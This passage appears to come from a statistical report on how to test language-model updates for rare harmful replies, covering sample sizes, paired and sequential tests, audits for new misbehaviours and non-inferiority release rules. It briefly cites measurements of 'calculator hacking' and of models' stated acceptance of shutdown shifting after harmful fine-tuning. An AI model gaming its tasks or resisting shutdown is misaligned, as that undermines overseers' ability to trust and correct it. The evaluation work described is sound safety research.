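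For forecasts, Williams and colleagues used the average of the Jeffreys distribution, $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, mainly to avoid forecasting a rate of exactly zero. After 200,000 clean replies, this average is 0.25 per 100,000. The upper bound from the rule of three is six times higher, at 1.5 per 100,000. Both figures are correct, but only the upper bound measures how high the rate could be.

### Repeated and related samples

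A developer with only 10,000 suitable prompts might sample each of them 100 times to get a million replies. These replies carry less information than a million replies to different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The *design effect* measures the loss. With $m$ replies per prompt it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. In terms of elicitation probabilities,

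$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)]}{r(1-r)},$$

which is the share of the total variance that Wang calls data noise. It is 0 for an evenly spread fault and 1 for a fully concentrated one.

The number of replies divided by the design effect is the number of independent replies that would estimate the rate equally precisely. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 100 replies per prompt, the design effect is 10.9, so the million replies are equivalent to about 92,000 independent ones.

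| Replies to each of 10,000 prompts | Total replies | Equivalent independent replies, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 53,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 99,000 |

However many replies the developer draws, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 100,000 (the number of prompts divided by $\rho$).

A fault concentrated in a few prompts is worse. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 always triggers the behaviour and all others are safe. A set of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt, however many times the developer samples each one. A developer who samples each prompt 100 times, sees a million clean replies and ignores the dependence between replies to the same prompt would claim an upper bound of 3 in a million. The true rate is 10 in a million, so about 90% of such tests would produce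 a false bound.

A clean sample also gives no way to estimate $\rho$, because it contains no harmful replies whose clustering could be measured. The safe course is to count prompts instead of replies. If none of the 10,000 prompts produced a harmful reply in 100 attempts, the share of prompts that would produce one in 100 attempts is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The behaviour rate cannot be higher than that share, because a prompt is at least as likely to produce a harmful reply in 100 attempts as in one. This bound holds for any $\rho$, but it is 100 times looser than the one the developer wanted to claim. If the developer has good reason to believe that $\rho$ is at most 0.1, perhaps from earlier versions with the same fault, the bound tightens to about 3.3 in 100,000.

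Different prompts can be related too. Zhao points out that requests may share a user, an incident, a set of retrieved documents or a server, and that 2,000 such responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. In a sample of real conversations, one person who repeatedly asks for the same forbidden thing can account for many of the harmful replies. A developer can limit this by keeping at most one conversation per user, or by recording which conversations belong together and analysing each group as a unit.

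### Behaviours that nobody named in advance

Bounding the rate of a named behaviour requires instructions for grading it. New kinds of misbehaviour have no such instructions, so an automated audit has to find them. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to be almost certain to catch it, and preregistered that rate, about 3 in 100,000, as their threshold.

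The calculation rests on two assumptions. The audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, and there are at most 10 new kinds. Williams and colleagues allowed a total error of 5%, meaning a 5% chance that any sufficiently common kind is missed. Dividing this equally among the 10 kinds leaves 0.5% for each. (The chance of missing at least one kind cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the kinds are related.) The threshold $\theta$ is then the rate at which a kind would occur fewer than 10 times with a probability of 0.5%:

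$$\Pr[\operatorname{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] = 0.005.$$

The number of times a rare event occurs closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. A Poisson count with a mean of 20.0 has a 0.5% chance of falling below 10. The threshold is therefore 20 divided by 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

This is nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three would give for a single named behaviour in the same sample. The next table shows where the difference comes from.

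| Occurrences the audit needs | Threshold for one possible new kind, per 100,000 | Threshold for up to 10 new kinds, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 17 | 18 |

Most of the increase comes from the audit's need for 10 occurrences. Doubling the limit on new kinds to 20 would raise the threshold only to about 3.0 in 100,000. But the threshold applies to each kind separately, so ten new kinds, each just below it, could together affect almost 29 in 100,000 conversations.

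The assumption about the audit is the weak point. Ten occurrences in 700,000 conversations is one in 70,000, and an audit might easily miss some of them or fail to group them together. If it has a 50% chance of detecting each occurrence, and still has to detect 10 to identify a new kind of misbehaviour, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is 29 per 100,000. A larger sample can compensate for a low detection rate. But if there is a 20% chance that the audit cannot recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, the chance of missing it is at least 20%, whatever the sample size.

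The audit's one known success was finding calculator hacking. At the rate measured for GPT-5.2, 11 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 77 cases. Finding a behaviour that common is weak evidence that the audit would find one that occurs only 10 times in a sample that size.

A developer could test the assumption by planting known kinds of misbehaviour in the sample, ten occurrences of each, and counting how many kinds the audit finds. By the same rule as for clean samples, an audit that found all 10 of 10 planted kinds could still miss up to 26% of kinds, at 95% confidence. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show that it misses fewer than 5%, and the result would apply only to kinds similar to the planted ones.

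### The limits of testing for very low rates

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

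Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the need for long testing, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so gaining confidence in the fixed program requires a long new period without failures.

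Targets for language models are usually less extreme per input. A flight computer that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion. A target of 1 harmful reply in 10 million is tens of millions of times looser. Supporting it would take 30 million clean replies, about 23 times the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues studied, which is expensive but possible. For a target of 1 in a billion, however, the developer would need 3 billion clean replies, and a service that sends a billion replies a day would still average one harmful reply a day at that rate.

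Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in their example falls to 16 days. Some dangerous requests to language models are also rare in use and quick to generate in a test. But a developer can only take advantage of this if they know what those requests look like and how often users send them.

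Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test implies about future use. For an observer with no prior belief, a system that has run for a certain time without failure has only an even chance of running for the same time again. For language models, a uniform prior gives a chance of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

that the next $m$ replies will be clean after $n$ clean replies in the test. After 30,000 clean replies, the chance of a clean first day in a service that sends a million replies a day is about 3%.

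Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what developers know about how they built a system and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but show how much the prior has to contribute. In one of their examples, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. To do so, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds almost nothing.

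Past successes rarely justify such a strong prior. If a method of building software has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A developer whose last ten updates introduced no severe fault could put the chance of a severe fault in the next update at about 8%. Even this estimate assumes that the updates are comparable and that the developer would have noticed any severe faults.

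A test adds less to such prior knowledge when the feared fault affects fewer replies. Suppose one update in ten introduces a severe fault that affects 1 reply in 100,000. A clean sample of 30,000 replies lowers the chance that the candidate has the fault from 10% to 7.6%, and a clean sample of 300,000 lowers it to about 0.5%. If the fault affected 1 reply in 1,000, even the smaller sample would practically rule it out. Prior evidence therefore helps a developer make a stronger claim from a test large enough to detect the fault, but it does little to make up for a test that was too small.

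Computing has since become cheaper, and when Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The number of tests then matters less than doubts about whether the test environment and the procedure for judging failures can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. Claims that go beyond the evidence remain common, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind them often turn out to be wrong.

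A developer can also make the model's own reliability less critical, for example by adding a separate filter that blocks harmful replies. If the model produces 1 harmful reply in 100,000 and the filter misses 1 in 100 of those, 1 reply in 10 million is harmful and gets through. The developer could establish both rates with feasible tests, but must measure the filter's miss rate on the model's own harmful replies. A filter that misses 1 in 100 ordinary test cases may do much worse on these, because inputs that one system handles badly are often hard for the other too. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in programs that separate teams write to the same specification, which fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

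For an update, the most obvious prior evidence is the baseline's own record, which may cover billions of replies. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this kind of argument as "stepwise improvement". It works best when each change is small and engineers understand how the changed part affects the rest. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and so no way to calculate how much of the old product's record applies to the new one.

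## Comparing the old and new versions

To find out whether the update made a behaviour more common, the developer has to compare the number of harmful replies from each version, and both counts vary by chance. Comparisons of rare behaviours therefore need very large samples. The developer can reduce the number of new replies needed by using old logs, giving both versions the same prompts, or stopping early when the result is clear.

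### Two independent samples

Suppose the developer draws $n$ replies from each version, on independently chosen prompts. The baseline's rate is $p_b$ and the candidate's is $p_c$. The difference between the two observed rates varies from test to test, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}.$$

If the versions are equally harmful, the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors in 5% of tests. A developer who raises the alarm only above that level therefore has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the candidate is worse by $\delta = p_c - p_b$, the observed differences scatter around $\delta$ instead of zero. For 80% of them to exceed the alarm level, $\delta$ must lie 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\delta$ must equal about 2.49 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

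$$n = \frac{6.183\,[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)]}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{6.183\,(p_b+p_c)}{(p_c-p_b)^2},$$

where the simpler form holds for rare behaviours.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the sample needed to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The formula gives

$$n = \frac{6.183 \times (0.0099 + 0.004975)}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}679$$

prompts per version, which matches Kaur's figure. A rise from 0.5% to 1% needs the same number. A two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, needs 4,670.

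For a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the formula gives about 1.9 million replies per version. This is also a doubling, but the behaviour is 500 times rarer, so the test needs about 500 times as many replies. In both cases the developer can expect about 19 harmful replies from the better version and 37 from the worse one, which is roughly how many it takes to detect a doubling.

| Increase from a baseline of 1 in 100,000 | Replies needed from each version | Expected harmful replies, baseline and candidate |
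|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.2 million | 62 and 93 |
| 2 times | 1.9 million | 19 and 37 |
| 3 times | 620,000 | 6 and 19 |
| 5 times | 230,000 | 2 and 12 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is less accurate when the counts are small. With the numbers in the last row, an exact test has about 76% power instead of 80%.

These figures are for testing one behaviour. A developer who tests 20 behaviours and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can allow a 0.25% chance for each behaviour. Detecting the doubling then takes about 4 million replies per version, up from 1.9 million.

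### What public test suites can detect

Public safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. Kaur simulated how often eight of them would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and none reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for the widely used AdvBench, with 520 prompts. If an update doubled a model's harm rate from 0.5% to 1%, a developer who ran AdvBench on both versions would find no significant difference more than three-quarters of the time.

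The audit shows what samples of these sizes can detect, and does not rank the benchmarks. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things. The XSTest prompts in the audit are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

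Kaur also calculates how strongly a single result should change an auditor's beliefs. Suppose the true rate is either $p$ or half of $p$. A clean run of $n$ replies multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about $e^{-np/2}$. A run with exactly one harmful reply multiplies them by about $2e^{-np/2}$. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when $np = \ln 2$, or

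$$p \approx \frac{0.69}{n}.$$

One harmful reply is stronger evidence than a clean run when the suspected rate is below 0.133% for a test of 520 prompts, or below about 0.7 in 100,000 for a test of 100,000. For example, with 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1 in 10,000, one harmful reply nearly doubles the odds. A clean run multiplies them by 0.97, so it is almost no evidence.

Above the crossing point, the clean run is stronger evidence. At a suspected rate of 1%, it divides the odds of that rate by about 14. One harmful reply among 520 also favours the lower rate here, dividing the odds by about 7, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful replies on average.

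### A behaviour that the baseline never showed

When an update introduces a new behaviour, the baseline usually gives no harmful replies and the candidate gives only a few. An exact test then works better than the normal approximation. It is based on how the total number of harmful replies divides between the two versions. If the samples are the same size and the rates are equal, each harmful reply is equally likely to have come from either version. For rare behaviours, this test gives practically the same result as Fisher's exact test, which OpenAI uses in its system cards.

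If all $c$ harmful replies came from the candidate, the p-value is $(1/2)^c$. Four such replies give 0.063 and five give 0.031, so the developer needs at least five to report a regression at the 5% level.

To have an 80% chance of seeing the new behaviour at least five times, the developer must draw enough replies to expect it 6.7 times on average. If the behaviour has a rate of $p$, that takes about $6.7/p$ replies from the candidate and the same number from the baseline. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 670,000 replies from each model. The smaller samples in Williams and colleagues' study had 200,000 replies. With that many from each model, a test would detect a new behaviour with a rate of 2 in 100,000 only 37% of the time.

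The exact test is also conservative. If two equally harmful versions would each produce one harmful reply on average, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1%, compared with the permitted 5%.

Sometimes the candidate produces two or three harmful replies and the baseline none, which is suspicious but not statistically significant. The developer can then send the prompts that triggered those replies to both versions many more times. If the candidate gives a harmful reply in 40 of 100 new attempts and the baseline in none, the candidate is clearly worse on that prompt. This does not show that its overall rate of harmful replies has risen, since the developer chose the prompt because the candidate had failed on it, and the candidate may have improved on others. A severe new fault may still justify stopping the release.

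### Using old logs as the baseline

The baseline has usually been in use for some time, so the developer may already have millions of its replies. *AgentAssay* points out that, in that case, only the candidate needs new runs. A larger baseline sample also makes each harmful reply from the candidate stronger evidence. With ten baseline replies for every candidate reply, a harmful reply has only a 1 in 11 chance of coming from the candidate if the rates are equal. Two harmful replies from the candidate and none from the baseline then give a p-value of $(1/11)^2$, or 0.008.

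| Baseline replies per candidate reply | Harmful candidate replies needed if the baseline has none | p-value | Candidate replies needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.031 | 6.7/p |
| 2 | 3 | 0.037 | 4.3/p |
| 4 | 2 | 0.040 | 3.0/p |
| 10 | 2 | 0.008 | 3.0/p |
| 20 | 1 | 0.048 | 1.6/p |

If there are four times as many old replies as new ones, two cases among the new replies are enough for significance, but only if the old replies contain none. With ten times as many, two are enough even if the old replies contain one. For a new behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer with 3 million old replies therefore needs about 300,000 new ones instead of 670,000.

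Old logs help less when the old version already shows the behaviour. If the test is meant to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, using ten times as many baseline replies as candidate replies reduces the candidate's sample from 1.9 million to 1.3 million. Unlimited logs could reduce it by only a third, because most of the chance variation comes from the candidate's own count.

The comparison is valid only if the developer grades the old replies the same way as the new ones. If both versions have a true rate of 1 in 10,000, but the grader that labelled the logs caught only half of the harmful replies, the candidate will seem twice as harmful. A test with 185,000 replies from each version would then show a false regression about half the time, and a larger sample would make this more likely. The safest approach is to keep the full text of old replies and grade them again with the current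 grader and instructions. The grader also needs the same information for both versions, such as the chain of thought.

The prompts and the software around the model must also match. Logs from last year may contain different requests. If the candidate's replies come from a simulated deployment, the baseline's should too, which means generating some new baseline replies.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

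A developer can also reduce chance variation by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the replies pair by pair. Only *discordant pairs*, in which one reply is harmful and the other is not, provide evidence about which version is worse.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact, one-sided form of it. If the two model versions are equally harmful overall, a discordant pair is equally likely to count against either one, so the p-value is again calculated as for fair coin tosses. Five discordant pairs against the candidate and none against the baseline give a p-value of 0.031, as before.

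The number of prompts needed for 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{6.183\,d}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of prompts that give a discordant pair. This share is

$$d = p_b + p_c - 2\operatorname{E}_x[p_b(x)\,p_c(x)],$$

where $p_b(x)$ and $p_c(x)$ are the two versions' elicitation probabilities for prompt $x$. The last term counts the prompts on which both versions happen to give a harmful reply. Without it, the formula is the same as for independent samples, so the size of this term determines how much pairing helps.

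The term is negligible if the fault is spread evenly across prompts. The developer draws the two replies separately, so using the same prompt does little to make them fail together. If the versions fail at rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, both would fail on the same prompt about twice in 100 million prompts.

Pairing helps more when a few prompts account for most of the risk. In the next table, the baseline fails only on a small set of risky prompts, and the candidate fails on that set and a second set of equal size. The overall failure rate therefore doubles, from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

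| Chance of a harmful reply to a risky prompt | Prompts needed with pairing | Replies needed per version without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 185,000 | 185,000 |
| 10% | 173,000 | 185,000 |
| 50% | 124,000 | 185,000 |
| 100% | 67,000 | 185,000 |

When both versions have the same elicitation probability on every prompt, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho$, the correlation between two replies to the same prompt, which also determines the design effect. Wang found that prediction noise tended to be larger than data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. If this also holds for harmful replies, $\rho$ is below one half and pairing reduces the required sample by less than half. For an entirely new behaviour, old logs are more useful than pairing, which doesn't reduce the sample at all because the baseline never fails and the two versions therefore share no failures.

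It is easy to plan a paired test with too small a sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a mistake in which a tester calculates the sample size from one version's variance and multiplies it by $1-\rho$. That factor should be applied to the variance of the difference, which includes both versions' variances. The mistake halves the sample size, which should have been about 1,028 in the worked example. With half the required sample, a test planned for 80% power has only about 55%.

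### How small a change paired tests have found

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used their test to check whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. They ran original and compressed versions of several open models on the same benchmark questions, usually more than 20,000 per comparison. The smallest overall drop in accuracy that the pooled test flagged was 0.29 percentage points (p = 0.025), in a version of Llama-3.3 70B that stored part of its working memory at lower precision.

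However, the test would not reliably catch losses of that size. The two versions' scores differed on 4.2% of about 20,000 questions, which implies that a true loss of 0.29 points would trigger an alarm about 65% of the time. The loss would have to be about 0.36 points for 80% power.

Kübler and colleagues flagged a model if any of three tests was significant. One test pooled all the questions, one looked for the most significant drop on a single benchmark, and one combined the separate p-values. Using all three helps to find damage confined to one subject but can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%.

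Pairing reduced the variance much more here than it would in a test of randomly sampled replies, because Kübler and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, where an unchanged model usually gives the same answer again. They calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and scores change on about 10% of questions, the paired variance is about one fifth of the unpaired variance. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to other hardware or software, still changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores. These changes went in both directions, and the test correctly found no degradation, whereas a developer who treated every changed score as damage would have rejected identical models.

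Kübler and colleagues recommend saving computation by dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran a baseline model ten times on 12,032 questions, with a little randomness, and the scores on 5,604 never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the score changes caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another.

Discarding prompts on which the baseline's behaviour never varies would be a dangerous shortcut in a test for new harm. The baseline replies harmlessly to nearly every prompt every time, so a developer would discard almost all the prompts, including those on which a new fault might appear. The changes missed in the experiment were on questions where the baseline had seemed completely stable.

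Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in safety-related behaviour instead of accuracy. Kaplan asked two small open models questions such as whether they would accept being shut down, with six paraphrases of most questions, and analysed each question and its paraphrases as one unit. The smallest change the tests would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the behaviour and the model. With 30 to 35 questions per behaviour, this method can detect broad shifts in a model's behaviour, but not harms that occur once in 10,000 replies.

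Kaplan also included a check that a developer could add to any comparison. Each model answered every question twice, and the test compared its two sets of answers. On the questions about self-interest, the difference was significant in 2 of 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. If the difference were significant much more often than that, the developer would know that the error bars were too narrow.

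### Stopping before the full sample

The calculations so far assume that the developer looks at the results once, after drawing the full sample. Looking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely, and with no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain. If the versions are equally harmful and the developer applies the exact test after every discordant pair, stopping at the first p-value below 5% or after 20 pairs, the chance of a false alarm is about 10%, compared with 2% for a single test after the twentieth pair.

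The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, the developer needs seven harmful replies from the candidate, instead of five, and none from the baseline.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets the developer check the results after every observation. The developer chooses two hypotheses, for example that the rates are equal and that the candidate's is double. The test tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the second hypothesis to their probability under the first. If the samples are equal and the fault is evenly spread, a harmful reply has a 1/2 probability of coming from the candidate under the first hypothesis and a 2/3 probability under the second. Each harmful reply from the candidate therefore multiplies the ratio by 4/3, and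 each one from the baseline multiplies it by 2/3.

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the developer reports a regression when the ratio reaches $0.80/0.05 = 16$ and stops without reporting one if the ratio falls to $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$. Ten harmful replies in a row from the candidate would be enough to report a regression.

At a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000, Wald's formulas put the average sample at roughly 115,000 replies from each version, whether the candidate's rate is the same or double, compared with 185,000 for the fixed test. The formulas slightly underestimate the sample size because the ratio usually overshoots its limit. If the candidate's rate is ten times the baseline, the test stops after about 12,000 replies from each version.

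A single run can still last longer than the fixed test. If neither version produces a harmful reply, the ratio never changes, so the developer must also set a maximum sample size. Stopping at the lower limit does not rule out an increase in harmful replies, because a run can easily end there when the increase is smaller than a doubling.

*AgentAssay* recommends this test for AI agents, where a single run may involve many steps and cost several dollars. In its example, an agent should pass 90% of its trials and the developer wants to detect a fall to 80%. *AgentAssay* gives a fixed sample size of 109 trials. For the sequential test, it gives an average of 52 trials if the agent still passes 90% and 34 if the pass rate has fallen to 80%. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's formulas give about 54 trials in both cases, which is about half the fixed sample. The example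 compares one version with a fixed standard, which takes fewer trials than comparing two versions.

AgentAssay suggests a further saving by starting the ratio from earlier test results instead of from 1. Its error guarantee then holds only if those results come from the same version or one with nearly the same pass rate. A developer who uses the baseline's results this way assumes that the candidate has changed little, which is what the test is meant to check.

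### Whether behavioural fingerprints need fewer runs

A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run. *AgentAssay* therefore reduces each run to a *behavioural fingerprint* of 14 numbers, including measures of tool use, number of steps, output length, errors and cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's test, which checks several averages at once. *AgentAssay* reports a detection power of 86% with about 20 runs, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing with 100 runs.

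The experiment does not support the conclusion that fingerprints detect regressions with fewer runs. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so it showed no regression, and a pass-or-fail test that raised no alarm was working correctly. The study also introduced no known faults, so nobody can tell how many of the fingerprint alarms were false. AgentAssay says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. It also reports 94% power for a method that made no new runs, although it acknowledges elsewhere that testing a new version for regressions requires runs of that version.

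Comparing several features of each run could work for faults that affect many runs, such as an agent starting to call the wrong tool. When several features shift together, a combined test can need fewer runs than a pass-or-fail test. In AgentAssay's sample-size formula, however, adding features increases the number of runs needed unless they make the two versions easier to tell apart. Rare harm may not appear in the test runs at all. If a fault occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, there is only a 0.2% chance that 20 runs will include it, however many features the developer records.

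### Detecting that a model has changed

Other methods detect any change in a model, whether harmful or not, and can be extremely cheap to run. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so the method compares their averages over repeated requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest possible amount of further training.

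Many services hide these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead look for prompts for which the model's top two choices of first token are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model can break the near-tie and make it always choose the same token. Their test uses five such prompts, with three replies to each. After one step of fine-tuning, it scored the changed model higher than an unchanged one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services, and one provider's public record confirmed that it had replaced the model.

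Fifteen one-token replies can be enough here because fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt, whereas a rare harmful behaviour appears in only a small fraction of replies. These tests also have a different null hypothesis, that the two models give identical distributions of replies, which is false whether an update makes a model safer or more dangerous. A developer who has just updated a model already knows that it has changed, so the methods are more useful to customers and auditors, who can use them to learn that a provider has replaced a model and that their earlier safety results may no longer apply.

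*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for describing specific differences between two versions without naming a harm in advance. A language model reads pairs of replies from the two versions, typically 20 pairs, and describes a difference between them. A second step tests that description on new replies, without revealing which version wrote them, and limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. The developer can then judge whether the difference is harmful. This method could reveal a common side effect that nobody had thought to test for, but a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies would almost never appear in the 20 pairs used to generate the description.

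Evidence of a general change in a model can still show that a test for harm was too narrow. Kaplan fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on good advice, but measurements of its internal activity showed a clear shift. Kaplan then asked the same questions with reasoning switched off, and the share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than for the version trained on good advice.

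## Certifying that the new version is no worse

Failing to find a regression does not show that the candidate is no worse. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. Researchers often infer more than this. Lakens cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal concluded that there was no effect.

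No sample can show that two rates are exactly equal, because some differences are always too small to detect. Certification therefore allows a margin, and a *non-inferiority test* passes the new version only if the data rule out an increase in the rate of harmful behaviour larger than that margin.

### Three release rules

Write $\hat\delta$ for the observed worsening (the candidate's rate minus the baseline's), $SE$ for its standard error and $m$ for the margin. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian distinguish three rules for releasing a candidate. Stated in terms of worsening, they are:

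- **Point estimate:** release if $\hat\delta \le m$.
- **No detected harm:** release if $\hat\delta - 1.645\,SE \le m$.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if $\hat\delta + 1.645\,SE \le m$.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the true worsening is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if the observed worsening is at most 0.05 + 0.1645 = 0.2145. This limit is slightly above the true worsening, so the harmful candidate passes with a probability of 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, the observed worsening must be at most 0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.1145. The candidate would have to look clearly better than the baseline, which happens with a probability of only 0.00083.

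The next table extends the example to other sample sizes. Doubling the standard error corresponds to using a quarter of the sample.

| Standard error | Harmful candidate passes: point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.8% | below 0.001% |

Under the non-inferiority rule, a candidate that is worse by more than the margin has less than a 5% chance of passing, however small the sample is. Under the no-detected-harm rule, its chance of passing approaches 95% as the sample shrinks.

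A candidate can also be detectably worse and still pass. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change when developers wrap a model in a scaffold, which is software that splits up or organises its work. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance.

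For a non-inferiority test with 80% power, the number of replies needed from each version is about

$$n = \frac{6.183\,(p_b+p_c)}{(m-\delta)^2},$$

where $\delta = p_c - p_b$ is the true worsening. This is the formula for comparing two versions, with $m-\delta$ in place of $\delta$. What matters is the distance between the truth and the margin, so a candidate that is acceptable but close to the margin needs a very large sample to pass.

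### Many slices and many candidates

An overall rate can hide a problem in one language or one kind of request, so a developer may require the candidate to pass separately on several slices of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulation of a candidate that is unacceptable on one slice, using fewer than 32 slices. They also simulated an acceptable candidate that was slightly better than the old model on every slice. Each slice again had 512 observations.

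| Slices | Harmful candidate released, no detected harm | Harmful candidate released, non-inferiority | Acceptable candidate released, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The no-detected-harm rule becomes more likely to miss a real problem as slices are added, because the tests share a total false-alarm rate of 5%. With 32 slices, each test is allowed only 0.16%, which makes every test less sensitive, including the one on the slice with the problem.

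The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. A candidate that is unacceptable on some slice can be released only if the test on that slice wrongly passes it, which has a probability of at most 5%. The tests on the other slices can only block the release, so they can't raise that probability, even if the results on different slices are related.

Testing more slices reduces power, but larger samples can restore it. The acceptable candidate passed almost every time once each slice had 2,048 observations. If 32 equally sized slices pass or fail independently, a candidate needs about a 99.3% chance of passing each one to have an 80% chance of passing them all. Each slice then needs about 2.7 times as much data as a single test would, so the whole test needs about 87 times as much.

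Searching among many candidates has the opposite effect and does require a correction. A developer who tests 100 versions and releases any that passes has 100 opportunities to approve a bad one by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the permitted loss. Without a correction, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

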